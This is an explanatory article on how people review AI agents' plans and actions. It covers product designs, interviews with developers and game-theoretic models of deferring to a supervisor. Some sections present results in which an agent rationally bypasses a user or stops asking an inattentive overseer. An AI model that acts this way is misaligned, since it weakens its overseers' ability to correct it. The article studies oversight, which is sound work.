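# Human oversight of AI agents by checking their planned actions against user preferences

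## How a person checks an AI agent's plan before it acts

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, browsing or paying. Unlike a chatbot that only lists flights, an agent can also buy the ticket. Its mistakes can therefore affect a bank account, a calendar or a code base, and some are hard to undo. One common safeguard is to have a supervisor review the agent's plan, a statement of its proposed steps, before it acts. The supervisor is the person who can approve, change or stop what the agent does, usually the user who set the task.

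Checking a plan is one form of human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. In the paper's account, an overseer monitors the system by comparing its behaviour with a benchmark, and intervenes when something is wrong, for instance by correcting an output or halting a process. An overseer who checks a plan does both before the agent acts. This makes intervening easier, because there are no actions to reverse yet. It probably makes monitoring harder, because the overseer has only a description of future events to go on, and the benchmark is whatever they want.

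### A trip to Amsterdam

For example, suppose a user in Paris has a meeting in Amsterdam at 14:00 and asks an agent to arrange the journey. The user expects to take the 08:00 train for 90 euros, but the agent plans a 06:00 flight for 180 euros. A 09:00 flight is also available for 230 euros.

The railway has cancelled the 08:00 train, and the agent has this information but the user does not. Without it, the plan looks absurd because it costs twice as much and starts in the middle of the night. The agent has also ranked the flights on the wrong assumption that only price matters to this user, who would pay 80 euros to avoid leaving before 07:00. For them, the early 180-euro flight is as bad as a 260-euro flight at a normal hour, so the 09:00 flight at 230 euros is better by 30 euros.

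The supervisor and agent disagree about the plan in two ways. They believe different things about the train, and this belief disagreement disappears once the agent passes on the news. They also weigh an early start differently, a preference disagreement that would remain even if they agreed on all the facts. Users can easily confuse the two. Someone who refuses the flight "because the train is cheaper" is right to reject the plan, but their reason is false.

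### From proposal to effect

The check begins when the agent proposes a plan. By then the agent has already chosen which sites to search, which options to drop and how to rank the rest, and the user may never learn of these choices. Plans also differ in how specific they are. "Take the 06:00 flight for 180 euros" names the flight, but a user who approves "Book the cheapest transport that arrives before 14:00" is approving a rule without seeing which option it will select.

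Next the interface displays the proposal, or part of it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses "trace" for everything an agent product shows about its progress. A trace can include an overview of the planned steps, descriptions of actions and the reasons for them, summaries, references and browser screenshots. Somebody has to read the trace, so a longer one isn't always better. In the Amsterdam case, a single line with the flight time and the fare would leave out both the cancelled train and the 09:00 alternative, and a reader might also miss them in a transcript of forty web searches.

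The supervisor then mentally compares what they see with what they want, which no product can do for them. The comparison depends on their understanding of the task, which in this case still includes a train that will not run.

The supervisor then approves the plan, edits it, rejects it, or asks a question first. Two numbers measure how well this check works. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of plans or actions against the supervisor's preferences that the supervisor stops. The false rejection rate, *f*, is the share of acceptable ones that the supervisor also stops. Either number alone is misleading. For example, a supervisor who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate, but the agent never gets to act.

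Finally, approval should release only the steps the supervisor saw, and rejection should stop the agent from acting. What the agent proposes next depends on how much it can learn from the rejection. It learns very little from a bare "no" to the 06:00 flight. If it keeps ranking by price, it will offer the 09:00 flight next, which happens to be right, but if there had been another dawn flight for 190 euros, it would have offered that instead. Saying "not before seven" would have ruled out both dawn flights.

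### Plan, action and result

A supervisor can run this check on a whole plan, a single action or a finished result. The later they run it, the less they can usually prevent.

Changing course is easiest when the user reviews the plan. They can swap one flight for the other, or decide not to fly and ask to join the meeting by video. Because they are looking at the whole task, they can object to the approach as well as to its details. Plan review doesn't catch what the plan leaves out, such as an insurance box that the airline's site ticks by default, or what changes afterwards, such as a fare that jumps at checkout.

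The supervisor reviews individual actions during the run. Just before paying, the agent raises a permission prompt, a request that the supervisor allow or refuse one specific action. A prompt is often more concrete than a plan because it states the exact amount and the company to be paid, and it lets the supervisor stop a charge that the plan never mentioned. But a request to pay an airline 180 euros doesn't show that a later flight exists, and a supervisor can allow ten sensible-looking actions in a row without noticing that together they book the wrong trip.

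Reviewing an agent's result can prevent more harm when someone can undo the work. If the agent has booked the wrong non-refundable ticket, a user who reads the confirmation can do little except avoid the same mistake next time. But if an agent's software changes stay in a draft until a developer accepts them, the developer can still keep a bad change from reaching customers, although the time the agent spent on it is lost.

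### The check in real products

Magentic-UI, a research interface from Microsoft for agents that use a web browser, run code and handle files, has all three kinds of review. As Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe it, the user can read and edit the plan before the agent starts, take over the live browser at any time, and must approve any action that the agent could not reverse. At the end, the interface shows the final answer with a summary of how the agent reached it. In their example, a user wants tickets for local museums. The user can change the plan so that the agent prefers the museums' own websites to third-party sellers, can do the clicking when the agent struggles with a page, and gives explicit approval before payment. The user can correct an error with these controls only if they notice it, for example that the agent has picked the wrong day.

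Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming, separates approval of plans from approval of actions. According to *Choose a permission mode*, a copy of the product's documentation, Claude in plan mode reads files, runs commands to explore the project, asks clarifying questions and writes a plan file, but does not edit the source code. The user then approves the plan before any changes start, according to Schram's *Plan mode*, a guide to running the agent from a phone. The user still gets permission prompts for commands and network requests during planning. The agent therefore takes some actions before the user checks its plan, just as the Amsterdam agent had to visit airline websites to learn the fares.

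Anthropic offers a range of permission modes that set which single actions an agent may take without a prompt. Manual mode, which prompts most often, puts every action up for review. Users can also write standing rules that allow or block particular tools. Anthropic notes that a rule denying a tool holds in every mode, even the one that otherwise bypasses permissions. Most new users, however, will no longer start with prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces the change for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. In auto mode, a model takes over much of the reviewing by allowing or blocking actions in the user's place. Users had been approving 97% of the prompts.

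OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, had to get the user's confirmation before taking steps with real-world effects. On sensitive sites such as email, it worked only while the user actively watched, and it declined some high-risk tasks. As in Magentic-UI, the user could take control of the browser. Such a design interrupts the supervisor less often than Manual mode does, but the supervisor has to trust the developer's judgement about which steps are consequential. With the Amsterdam plan, the agent would ask for confirmation before buying the 06:00 ticket but not before leaving the 09:00 flight out of the comparison, which was the plan's mistake.

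### What developers do in practice

Products show which checks are possible, but not which ones people carry out. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work at least once a week. They conducted the interviews in July and August 2025 and found four forms of oversight work.

A priori control takes place before the agent starts a task. Developers write instructions that the agent reads at the start of every job, set how much it may do alone, or keep a list of things it must never delete. Some developers put a lot of time into this, while others left the default settings untouched. In co-planning, the developer and agent draft the plan together. The developer questions it, cuts the task into small pieces that are easy to test, and sometimes writes the crucial lines of code to show what they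 mean. Knowing how much to spell out is the hard part. In one developer's example, the task is a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent writes code for exactly that route, whereas an engineer would have seen that the program needs a setting for the length of the break.

Few of the developers interviewed watched the agent while it worked (real-time monitoring), and those who did mostly skimmed. One had found that correcting an agent halfway didn't bring it back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. The developers talked most about reviewing finished work (post hoc review). How closely they checked it depended on the stakes, from one who read and approved every line to another who was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

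Several of the developers also checked the plan instead of the work. One described looking at the plan, objecting if something in it seemed wrong, and ignoring whatever the agent did in between. This is understandable, since a plan is much shorter than the resulting code. But a single reading of the plan then replaces all the later checks, which is only safe if the agent follows the plan.

Seventeen interviews can show that these practices exist but not how common they are. Twelve of the participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. The answers fall into stages partly because the interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run. The tasks were also small, which Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect is why monitoring seemed optional. Treating it as optional may work poorly with agents that people now leave running for hours.

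European law will eventually require some of this. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely (European Commission, *Article 14*). It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that books flights would therefore probably fall outside Article 14 even after those dates.

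### What has to go right

The check can save the trip to Amsterdam only if four conditions are met. First, the user has to know what they want, including that they would pay 80 euros to avoid leaving before 07:00. They may have had no reason to work that out before the 06:00 flight appeared on the screen. Second, the display has to show what matters, here the cancelled train and the 09:00 flight, where the user will see it. Third, the user has to read the plan carefully, which is easier on the first request of the day than on the fiftieth. Finally, the agent has to book the flight in the plan.

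The user's objection must also be able to change what the agent does. Gaube and colleagues say that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that action is necessary and have enough control to carry it out. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can leave people responsible for preventing harm but without the power to do so. A user who gets to object only after the agent has paid for a non-refundable ticket is in that position.

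## When the power to reject a plan improves the outcome

A supervisor's veto improves the outcome when the harm it prevents outweighs the good it blocks. Researchers built a simple model of this tradeoff to study whether an AI system would let people switch it off, but the model fits any agent that can either act or ask first.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a robot and a human, who correspond to the agent and the supervisor here. The agent has one plan, which is worth some amount *U* to the supervisor, positive if it would leave them better off and negative if worse off. The supervisor knows *U*, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent's goal is to make the outcome as good as possible for the supervisor.

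The agent moves first and has three options. It can carry out the plan without asking, which yields *U*. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait for the supervisor, who either allows it, yielding *U*, or switches the agent off, yielding 0. For the trip to Amsterdam, these options are buying the ticket, giving up on the task, and showing the user the plan. Both players receive the same payoff, so they differ only in what they know.

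Suppose the supervisor is perfectly rational and allows the plan exactly when *U* is not negative. Proposing then yields *U* when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad, which is max(*U*, 0). An agent that doesn't ask has to settle on one option for all cases. Acting yields E[*U*] on average and switching off yields 0, so the best it can do is the larger of the two. The gain from deferring to the supervisor is the difference:

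gain = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

This gain is never negative, because the supervisor can choose case by case while the agent has to make one choice for all cases. Formally, max(*U*, 0) is always at least *U* and at least 0, so its average is at least E[*U*] and at least 0, and therefore at least the larger of the two.

If the agent is certain of *U*, the two terms are equal and the gain is zero. The gain is also zero if the agent is unsure of the size of *U* but sure of its sign. For example, a person would approve a plan whether it was worth 5 or 50, so asking them wouldn't change the outcome. The gain is positive only when the agent is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

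For example, suppose a plan is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting without asking yields 8 − 6 = 2 on average. A perfect supervisor approves the plan when it is good and rejects it when it is bad, which raises the average by 6, to 8. If good and bad were equally likely, acting without asking would yield −10 on average, so an unsupervised agent would do better to drop the plan and get 0. A perfect supervisor would raise that average to 5, because the agent could then carry out the plan when it is good.

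Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard theorem that free information can't hurt a rational decision-maker, who can always ignore it. Here the information is the supervisor's answer, which tells the agent whether *U* is positive.

The result depends on the supervisor knowing *U* and acting on it. If their answers were unrelated to *U*, proposing the plan would lead to a random choice between acting and switching off, which is never better on average than always taking the better of the two options. A supervisor who approves every plan without reading it doesn't help either, because their answer is always the same.

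The formula's result also depends on whose probabilities go into it. An agent that decides for itself whether to ask the user will use its own. The Amsterdam agent wrongly assumed that only price mattered to the user, so by its own estimate, asking about departure times would have gained nothing. The mistake that made the question valuable also kept the agent from recognizing its value. A developer who makes approval compulsory takes this decision away from the agent, and should use their own estimate of how often the agent's plans go wrong.

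Making agents doubt themselves more could help solve this, but it can also make them less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated an agent that gets a noisy reading of what a customer wants. Exaggerating the agent's doubt made it more likely to ask, but it produced the most value when its doubt matched the evidence. The loss from exaggerated doubt was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from, because an agent that ignores good evidence about the customer often proposes the wrong action.

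### Supervisors who make mistakes and take time

Real supervisors miss some bad plans and reject some good ones, and reviewing plans takes time from their other work. The catch rate *d* is the share of bad plans they reject, and the false rejection rate *f* is the share of good plans they reject. The value of the time spent reviewing a plan is *c*, in the same units as the plan's value.

The plan from the last example shows how these combine (the numbers are only an illustration). The good version goes ahead unless the supervisor wrongly rejects it, which contributes 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *f*). The bad version goes ahead if the supervisor misses it, which costs 0.2 × 30 × (1 − *d*). The reviewed plan is therefore worth

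8(1 − *f*) − 6(1 − *d*) − *c* = 2 + 6*d* − 8*f* − *c*

Without review it is worth 2, so review adds 6*d* − 8*f* − *c*. Three supervisors get very different results:

| Supervisor | *d* | *f* | What review adds, before the cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.05 | 5.4 − 0.4 = 5.0 |
| Inattentive | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Inattentive and fussy | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.9 − 0.96 = −0.06 |

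The careful supervisor is worth having if the effort of checking a plan is valued at less than 5. The inattentive one is worth having only if that effort is valued at less than 0.5, and just opening the window to look at the plan may take more than that. The inattentive and fussy supervisor does harm even if checking takes no effort. This supervisor rejects a larger share of bad plans than of good ones, but there are four good plans for every bad one, and at these stakes the loss from rejecting good plans outweighs the benefit of stopping bad ones.

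In general, let *p* be the probability that the plan is good, *G* what a good plan gains and *L* what a bad plan loses. If the agent would otherwise go ahead, then

value of review = (1 − *p*) × *L* × *d* − *p* × *G* × *f* − *c*

When reviewing a plan takes no effort, review helps only if *d*/*f* is greater than *pG* / ((1 − *p*)*L*). In the example, that threshold is 8/6, or about 1.33. The fussy supervisor's ratio is 1.25, so their review does not help.

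If the plan is bad on average, the agent should drop it when nobody is available to review it, so the value without review is 0. Review is then worth *pG*(1 − *f*) − (1 − *p*)*L*(1 − *d*) − *c*. With even odds of +10 and −30, review by the careful supervisor is worth 3.25 before subtracting *c*, while review by the inattentive supervisor is worth −8, which is much worse than not using the agent.

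Review adds less as agents improve. If only 2% of plans are bad instead of 20%, the formula gives 0.6*d* − 9.8*f* − *c*, and the careful supervisor's contribution drops from 5 to 0.05. The supervisor is as accurate as before, but there are few bad plans to catch, and occasional false rejections now lose nearly as much value as correct rejections save. If each failure caused a loss of 300 instead of 30, the contribution would rise back to about 4.9. So for a reliable agent, review makes sense mainly where a failure would cause a very large loss.

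Approval rates alone are weak evidence about *d* and *f*. Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts. If 20% of the prompts had been bad, a 3% rejection rate would have meant a catch rate of at most 0.15, even if every rejection was correct. If only 3% had been bad, the same approval rate could have come from perfect review. Measuring *d* and *f* separately requires checking which plans were bad.

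Without the term for the effort of checking the plan, this formula is the main result of *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017). The paper reduces the agent's decision to five numbers: how likely the plan is to be good, its average value when good, its average value when bad, and how likely the human is to decide correctly in each case. Because game theory assumes rational players, the paper models a human who errs as a rational player who wants the opposite of what is good for them. This is a strange account of human psychology, but the calculation uses only the error rates.

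It also assumes that the supervisor misses large losses as often as small ones. Suppose half of the bad plans would each cause a loss of 1 and the other half a loss of 59, for an average of 30. A supervisor who catches all the small losses and none of the large ones has a catch rate of 0.5 but prevents only a sixtieth of the total loss. When errors depend on the stakes, *d* has to be the share of the total loss that the supervisor prevents, and *f* the share of the total gain that they block.

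### Which mistakes the models allow

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that the supervisor makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Their "noisily rational" human allows a plan of value *U* with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where β measures how noisy the human's judgement is. At β = 0 the human is never wrong, and as β grows their decisions approach a coin toss. With β = 10, this supervisor would allow the +10 plan 73% of the time and the −30 plan only 5% of the time. They would reject about a quarter of the good plans but still add about 3.6, because they would stop almost all of the harmful ones.

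This assumption is generous because, under the formula, any supervisor, however noisy, rejects a harmful plan more than half of the time, so no value of β produces a catch rate of 0.15. The model covers someone who weighs each plan and sometimes misjudges it, but not someone who clicks "approve" out of habit, which is the case that matters most for permission prompts.

Within the model, the agent should balance its own doubt against the human's noise. If the agent's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from asking is

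σ² × (how strongly approval responds to *U*, on average) − |μ| × (the chance that the human overrules the agent's best guess)

The first part is the benefit of an informative answer, which grows with the agent's uncertainty. The second part is what the agent would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. When the agent is nearly sure and the human's answers are very noisy, the second part is larger. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

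*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds an earlier step in which the agent learns what the human likes. The human sends it a list of choices, such as which of two risottos they prefer when the recipes differ only in the amount of butter. The agent estimates their tastes from the list, then decides whether to try a new recipe, stick with the old one, or let the human choose. The human's choices contain random noise, both in the list and in the final decision.

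With a perfectly rational human, deferring is never the worse choice. With a noisy human, an agent defers if its uncertainty about their preferences outweighs the noise, and never defers if it is certain. These results match those from 2016, but the first changes if communication reduces utility. An agent that is certain then never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, because it expects no gain from asking that would offset the loss. This is true even if its certainty is unjustified.

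Benavoli and colleagues also compared four ways of estimating the human's tastes, using 1,000 simulations in which the agent saw 30 noisy preferences and had to decide whether to defer. An agent that kept only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Agents that kept track of the range of possible tastes sometimes deferred, and how precisely they calculated that range made little difference. An agent that decides when to defer therefore needs at least a rough estimate of its own uncertainty.

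They advise people who value the off switch not to penalise communication. This makes sense if the penalty is one that a designer chose to impose. But reading takes up a supervisor's time, and an agent that left that time out of its calculation would ask too often.

### When the agent knows more than the supervisor

All of these models assume that the human knows what the plan is worth, apart from some noise. The user in the Amsterdam example didn't, because they hadn't heard about the cancelled train. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and lets each player see only part of the situation. The human is still perfectly rational, answering still takes no time or effort, both players still want the same thing, and they play only once.

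In their main example, a user wants to delete some files with an agent's help. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The agent has obtained some code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the agent knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

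| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing gets deleted) | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks. A user on version 1.0 faces +3 or −5 with equal odds, an average of −1, so they refuse. A user on version 2.0 faces −1 or +5, an average of +2, so they agree. The code runs only in the two version 2.0 cases, so the average over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

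The agent can instead run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. Legacy code yields +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. The user refuses modern code on version 1.0, which yields 0, and accepts it on version 2.0, which yields +5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best the two can do, and the agent bypasses a perfectly rational user half of the time. If asked, the user would have blocked legacy code on version 1.0, where it works, for fear that it was modern code.

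The problem comes from what the user doesn't know, and telling them is better than bypassing them. If the agent could say which kind of code it had, the user would run it in exactly the two cases where it works, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, there is a best strategy in which it always waits for the human. More broadly, a player who knows everything relevant that the other knows can safely make the decision alone. This is a strong reason for plan review to show the user the news about the train as well as the flight.

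Partial remedies, such as giving the agent more messages to choose from, have less predictable effects. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the agent can send only a limited number of different messages, and allowing one more makes it switch from always asking to almost never asking. Extra messages can't make the best achievable result worse, since the players can ignore them, but they can make possible a better joint strategy in which the agent asks less often.

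Giving the human more information can have the same effect. One variant of the file game has three versions of the operating system. If the user sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2, the agent's best strategy is to ask about both kinds of code. If the user can see the full number, the agent should ask about only one kind, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. So how often an agent asks is a poor measure of how well the oversight works.

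These strategies are best only when judged by the game's payoffs. Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may leave out part of what the human cares about, and that an agent that maximises it without asking the human could then do real damage. They also do not settle how often such situations occur in practice.

### The Oversight Game

Agents take too many steps for anyone to check them all. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model this as a game that the agent and the supervisor play at each step. A pretrained system, which stays unchanged, proposes an action. The agent then chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", while the supervisor chooses to "trust" or "oversee". They choose simultaneously because people in practice have to decide how closely to watch before they know what will come up. If the agent asks and the supervisor oversees, the supervisor can replace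 the action or shut the system down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

The paper's main guarantee is that if the agent benefits from switching from asking to playing at some point, which gives it more autonomy, the switch does not leave the human supervisor worse off.

For this to hold, the game has to be a Markov potential game. In such a game, the players share a quantity called the potential, and when only one player changes strategy, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as the potential. Each player's payoff therefore equals the potential plus a remainder that depends only on what the other player does. The guarantee also needs the "ask-burden" assumption that the supervisor's remainder doesn't shrink when the agent stops asking. This rules out supervisors who benefit simply from being asked.

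If the agent gains by no longer asking, the potential rises by the same amount. The supervisor's payoff changes by that rise plus the change in their remainder. Neither is negative, which proves that the supervisor's payoff does not fall.

The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the supervisor identical payoffs. The guarantee is then almost trivial, since anything that helps one helps the other. Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as specifications for a designer to build in, but a designer can set only the agent's reward. The hard part is matching that reward to the supervisor's preferences, which the designer doesn't control.

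The guarantee weakens if the match is imperfect. If the two players' total payoffs can differ by up to δ, the supervisor is sure to benefit from the agent's autonomy only if the agent gains more than 2δ from it. If each player's reward at each step can differ from a common reward by up to κ, the supervisor may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step relative to the present one. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, the worst-case loss is 40, because small differences can add up over a long task.

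The guarantee is also weak when the supervisor is inattentive, because it compares playing with asking this particular supervisor. If they always choose "trust", asking never changes what happens, so the agent can stop asking without making them worse off, however harmful the action is. The theorem still holds in that case, but it gives no protection. Overman and Bayati also deliberately prevent the supervisor from stepping in when the agent plays, to study when an agent would choose to defer. Products such as Magentic-UI, where the user can take over at any time, offer more protection than the game does.

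The paper also proves that safety does not always require constant supervision. Suppose both players receive a penalty for unsafe actions and a small penalty for each question and each intervention. If any pair of strategies is completely safe, there is a safe pair with the least possible oversight, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone without giving up safety. To use this result, the designer has to specify in advance which actions are unsafe.

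Overman and Bayati first tested the idea in a small grid world, where they put lava on an efficient route the agent had already learned. The simulated supervisor could recognise lava but knew nothing about the goal, and corrected the agent by picking a random safe move. After training, the agent avoided the lava and still reached its goal, with questions and interventions at about 28% of steps. A supervisor who is much worse at the task than the agent can therefore keep it safe if they can recognise danger.

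A second test used 144 office and household tasks with missing instructions. In one, a user asks the agent to place their first trade on Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, without saying how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. On average, the trained agent asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones, and the supervisor chose to oversee at 99.8% and 2.7%. But the "human" in this test was a second language model, trained on the same reward. The simulation also made a risky step safe whenever the agent asked and the supervisor oversaw, which assumes a catch rate of 1. The test therefore shows that two models can learn when a check is worthwhile, but not whether a person would find the error.

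### Whether a question counts as a warning

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information on both sides to the Oversight Game. The supervisor knows what they value, and the agent knows how good its proposal is. In the leading example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors have detected that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will probably fall, but the floor operator can't see this.

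The operator values the grasp at +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and thinks there is a 30% chance that it isn't. Their expected value is therefore 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, which is slightly favourable, so they would approve the grasp if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so a robot that predicts this answer doesn't ask, and it carries out a grasp whose true expected value to the operator is −840.

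Both sides want the same outcome, and neither is irrational in the usual sense, but the operator makes the mistake of judging the proposal without considering why the robot asked. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, being asked would lower the operator's estimate from +49 to −840, and they would stop the grasp. Asking would be worthwhile even though the robot puts the probability that the operator minds toppled stacks at one half. In the 30% of cases with a hazard, it would avoid an expected loss of 420 and incur a penalty of 100, for an average gain of 96 across all cases.

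Some of the harm occurs because the model only allows Tong's robot to go ahead or ask. The agent in the off-switch game can also drop a plan it expects to be bad. That option would prevent the accident whenever the robot estimated that the grasp had negative value. It wouldn't help a robot that expects most operators to care more about speed than about spills.

An operator who ignores the meaning of a question can still learn from experience. In this example, they would start to intervene once they put the chance of a hazard above about 34%, which would take one or two toppled stacks. Tong also considers a robot that asks about every hazard from the start, even though the operator will let it go ahead the first time. After that one ignored question and one risky grasp, the operator takes later requests seriously.

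Tong suggests designing interfaces so that questions are credible, or so rare that they stand out. Permission prompts often do the opposite. When an agent asks before every command, being asked doesn't help a supervisor tell whether a command is dangerous. A supervisor who has just approved fifty harmless commands has good reason to expect the next to be harmless too.

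## What the supervisor compares the plan with

In the off-switch game, the supervisor already knows *U*, the plan's value to them. Real supervisors have to estimate that value as they review the plan, using what they believe about the options and what they care about. They need information if their beliefs are wrong, and a different plan if they want something other than what the agent assumed.

### Beliefs and preferences in the Amsterdam plan

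One way to separate the two is to combine each side's beliefs with each side's preferences and see which journey comes out best:

| | Minding an early start | Minding only the price |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that the 08:00 train runs | Train, 90 euros | Train, 90 euros |
| Knowing that it is cancelled | 09:00 flight, 230 euros | 06:00 flight, 180 euros |

The user starts in the top left cell and the agent in the bottom right. When the user learns of the cancellation, they move down a row. The user and the agent now have the same belief but still prefer different flights.

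In the top row, both sets of preferences lead to the same train. As long as that train is in service, the agent could book this trip every week and nobody would find out that it ignores early starts. A long record of approved plans is therefore weak evidence that an agent shares the user's preferences, because both sets of preferences may have led to the same choice every time.

People's stated preferences can also reflect their beliefs about the agent. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed people pairs of clips of a self-driving car driving legally, one faster and one more cautious, and asked which they preferred. One group had first watched the car drive well, and another had watched it drift across lanes and crash. In the most confident answers, the group that saw the crash leaned more towards caution. The effect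 was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video beforehand. Presumably both groups disliked crashes equally but differed in how much they trusted the car. A user who rejects an ambitious plan may likewise want the result but doubt that the agent can achieve it.

### Real and apparent conflicts

A conflict between plan and user is real if the user would still reject the plan after learning the relevant facts, and only apparent if the facts would change their mind. Real conflicts don't always come from preferences. If the meeting has moved to Rotterdam and only the user knows, both sides want the same thing, but the user is right to stop the plan. The best response depends on whether the conflict is real and whether the user notices it:

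| | The user notices a conflict | The user notices nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | Reject or edit the plan, and say why | Show the user the hidden choice before they approve |
| Apparent conflict | Supply the missing fact, then ask again | Let the plan go ahead |

A missed disagreement occurs when a real conflict goes unnoticed and the user approves a plan they would reject if they understood it. This lowers the catch rate. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) distinguishes three ways in which people overlook an AI system's choices. The interface may hide the choice, as when the Amsterdam plan leaves out the 09:00 flight. It may show the choice where it is hard to notice, such as deep in a list of search results. Or the user may see the choice without recognising it as one, because "the best flight is at 06:00" sounds like a fact about flights. Offering several options doesn't always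 help. The paper cites research on prototypes in which people commented on the differences between two designs and neglected what the designs had in common. Similarly, a user choosing between two dawn flights may compare the airlines without considering whether they want to fly that early.

Suppose a colleague is making the same trip and doesn't mind getting up early. For them, the 06:00 flight is the best remaining option. If they object that the train is cheaper, unaware that it has been cancelled, the plan only appears to conflict with their preferences, and refusing it would be a false rejection. The agent should tell them about the cancellation before it changes the plan. If it instead concluded that they dislike flying, its next plan would be worse. People can be very sure of a false rejection. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments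 in which participants confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action.

If the colleague has forgotten about the train and approves the plan, it is still right for them. Interrupting them would take time and change nothing, although a short note about the cancellation might prevent confusion later.

Neither the agent nor the user can easily tell which case they are in, because the agent knows about the train but not how the user feels about early starts, and the user doesn't know about the train. Each first has to tell the other what they know.

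### When the same facts lead to different conclusions

Sharing facts doesn't always end a disagreement. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky et al., 2023) distinguishes divergence, a difference between two parties' judgements, from misalignment, a difference in how they represent the problem. If the user thinks there is a 95% chance that the train will run and the agent thinks there is a 1% chance, their judgements diverge by 0.94. Misalignment can lead parties to draw different conclusions from the same fact. For example, early astronomers knew that the stars look the same size all year. Those who put the Earth at the centre concluded that it stays the same distance from the stars, while those who put the sun there concluded that the stars are too far away for the Earth's movement to change how big they look.

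In a travel plan, the agent might take "arrive before 14:00" to mean landing by then, while the user means being in the meeting room by then. Both can read the same timetable and conclude that it meets the requirement as they understand it. One conflicting answer is enough to reveal a divergence, but detecting misalignment takes a pattern of answers. People also tend not to suspect misalignment. Oktar and colleagues cite research estimating that 10 to 30 versions of even simple concepts exist in the population, and finding that people wrongly assumed others shared theirs.

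Differences of ability can look like differences of preference too. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed a way to separate them for two learned policies, which are programs that choose an action in each situation. They let policy A act and check at every step what policy B would have done. Where the two differ, they follow each policy separately for a set number of steps, record where it ends up, and hand control back to A. They count a disagreement as one of preference only if it passes three tests:

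1. Both policies are confident. The researchers convert each policy's scores for the possible actions into shares that add up to 1. The average of the two policies' top shares must exceed 0.8.
2. Both policies see about the same potential in the starting situation. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings must differ by less than 0.1.
3. Both policies are about equally satisfied with their own results. A's rating of where A ended up and B's rating of where B ended up must also differ by less than 0.1.

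The last test excludes cases of incompetence. If a policy ends up in a state that it rates poorly, it has failed by its own standard, so its choice doesn't show that it had a different goal.

The researchers tried this on a simulated car that had to merge into a lane with another car in it. A cautious baseline policy slowed down and merged behind the other car. They compared it with policies trained with a weight of 1, 2, 3 or 4 on progress. The policy with a weight of 1 also merged behind the other car. It chose a different action from the baseline 1,490 times, but none of these disagreements passed the tests. The policies with weights of 2, 3 and 4 merged in front, and 182, 216 and 927 of their disagreements passed, out of roughly 2,500 to 2,800 for each policy. Two policies with the same training goal disagreed at least 1,843 times, and a trained and a barely trained policy disagreed at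 least 2,001 times. Neither comparison had any preference disagreements, so the number of disagreements reveals very little about preferences.

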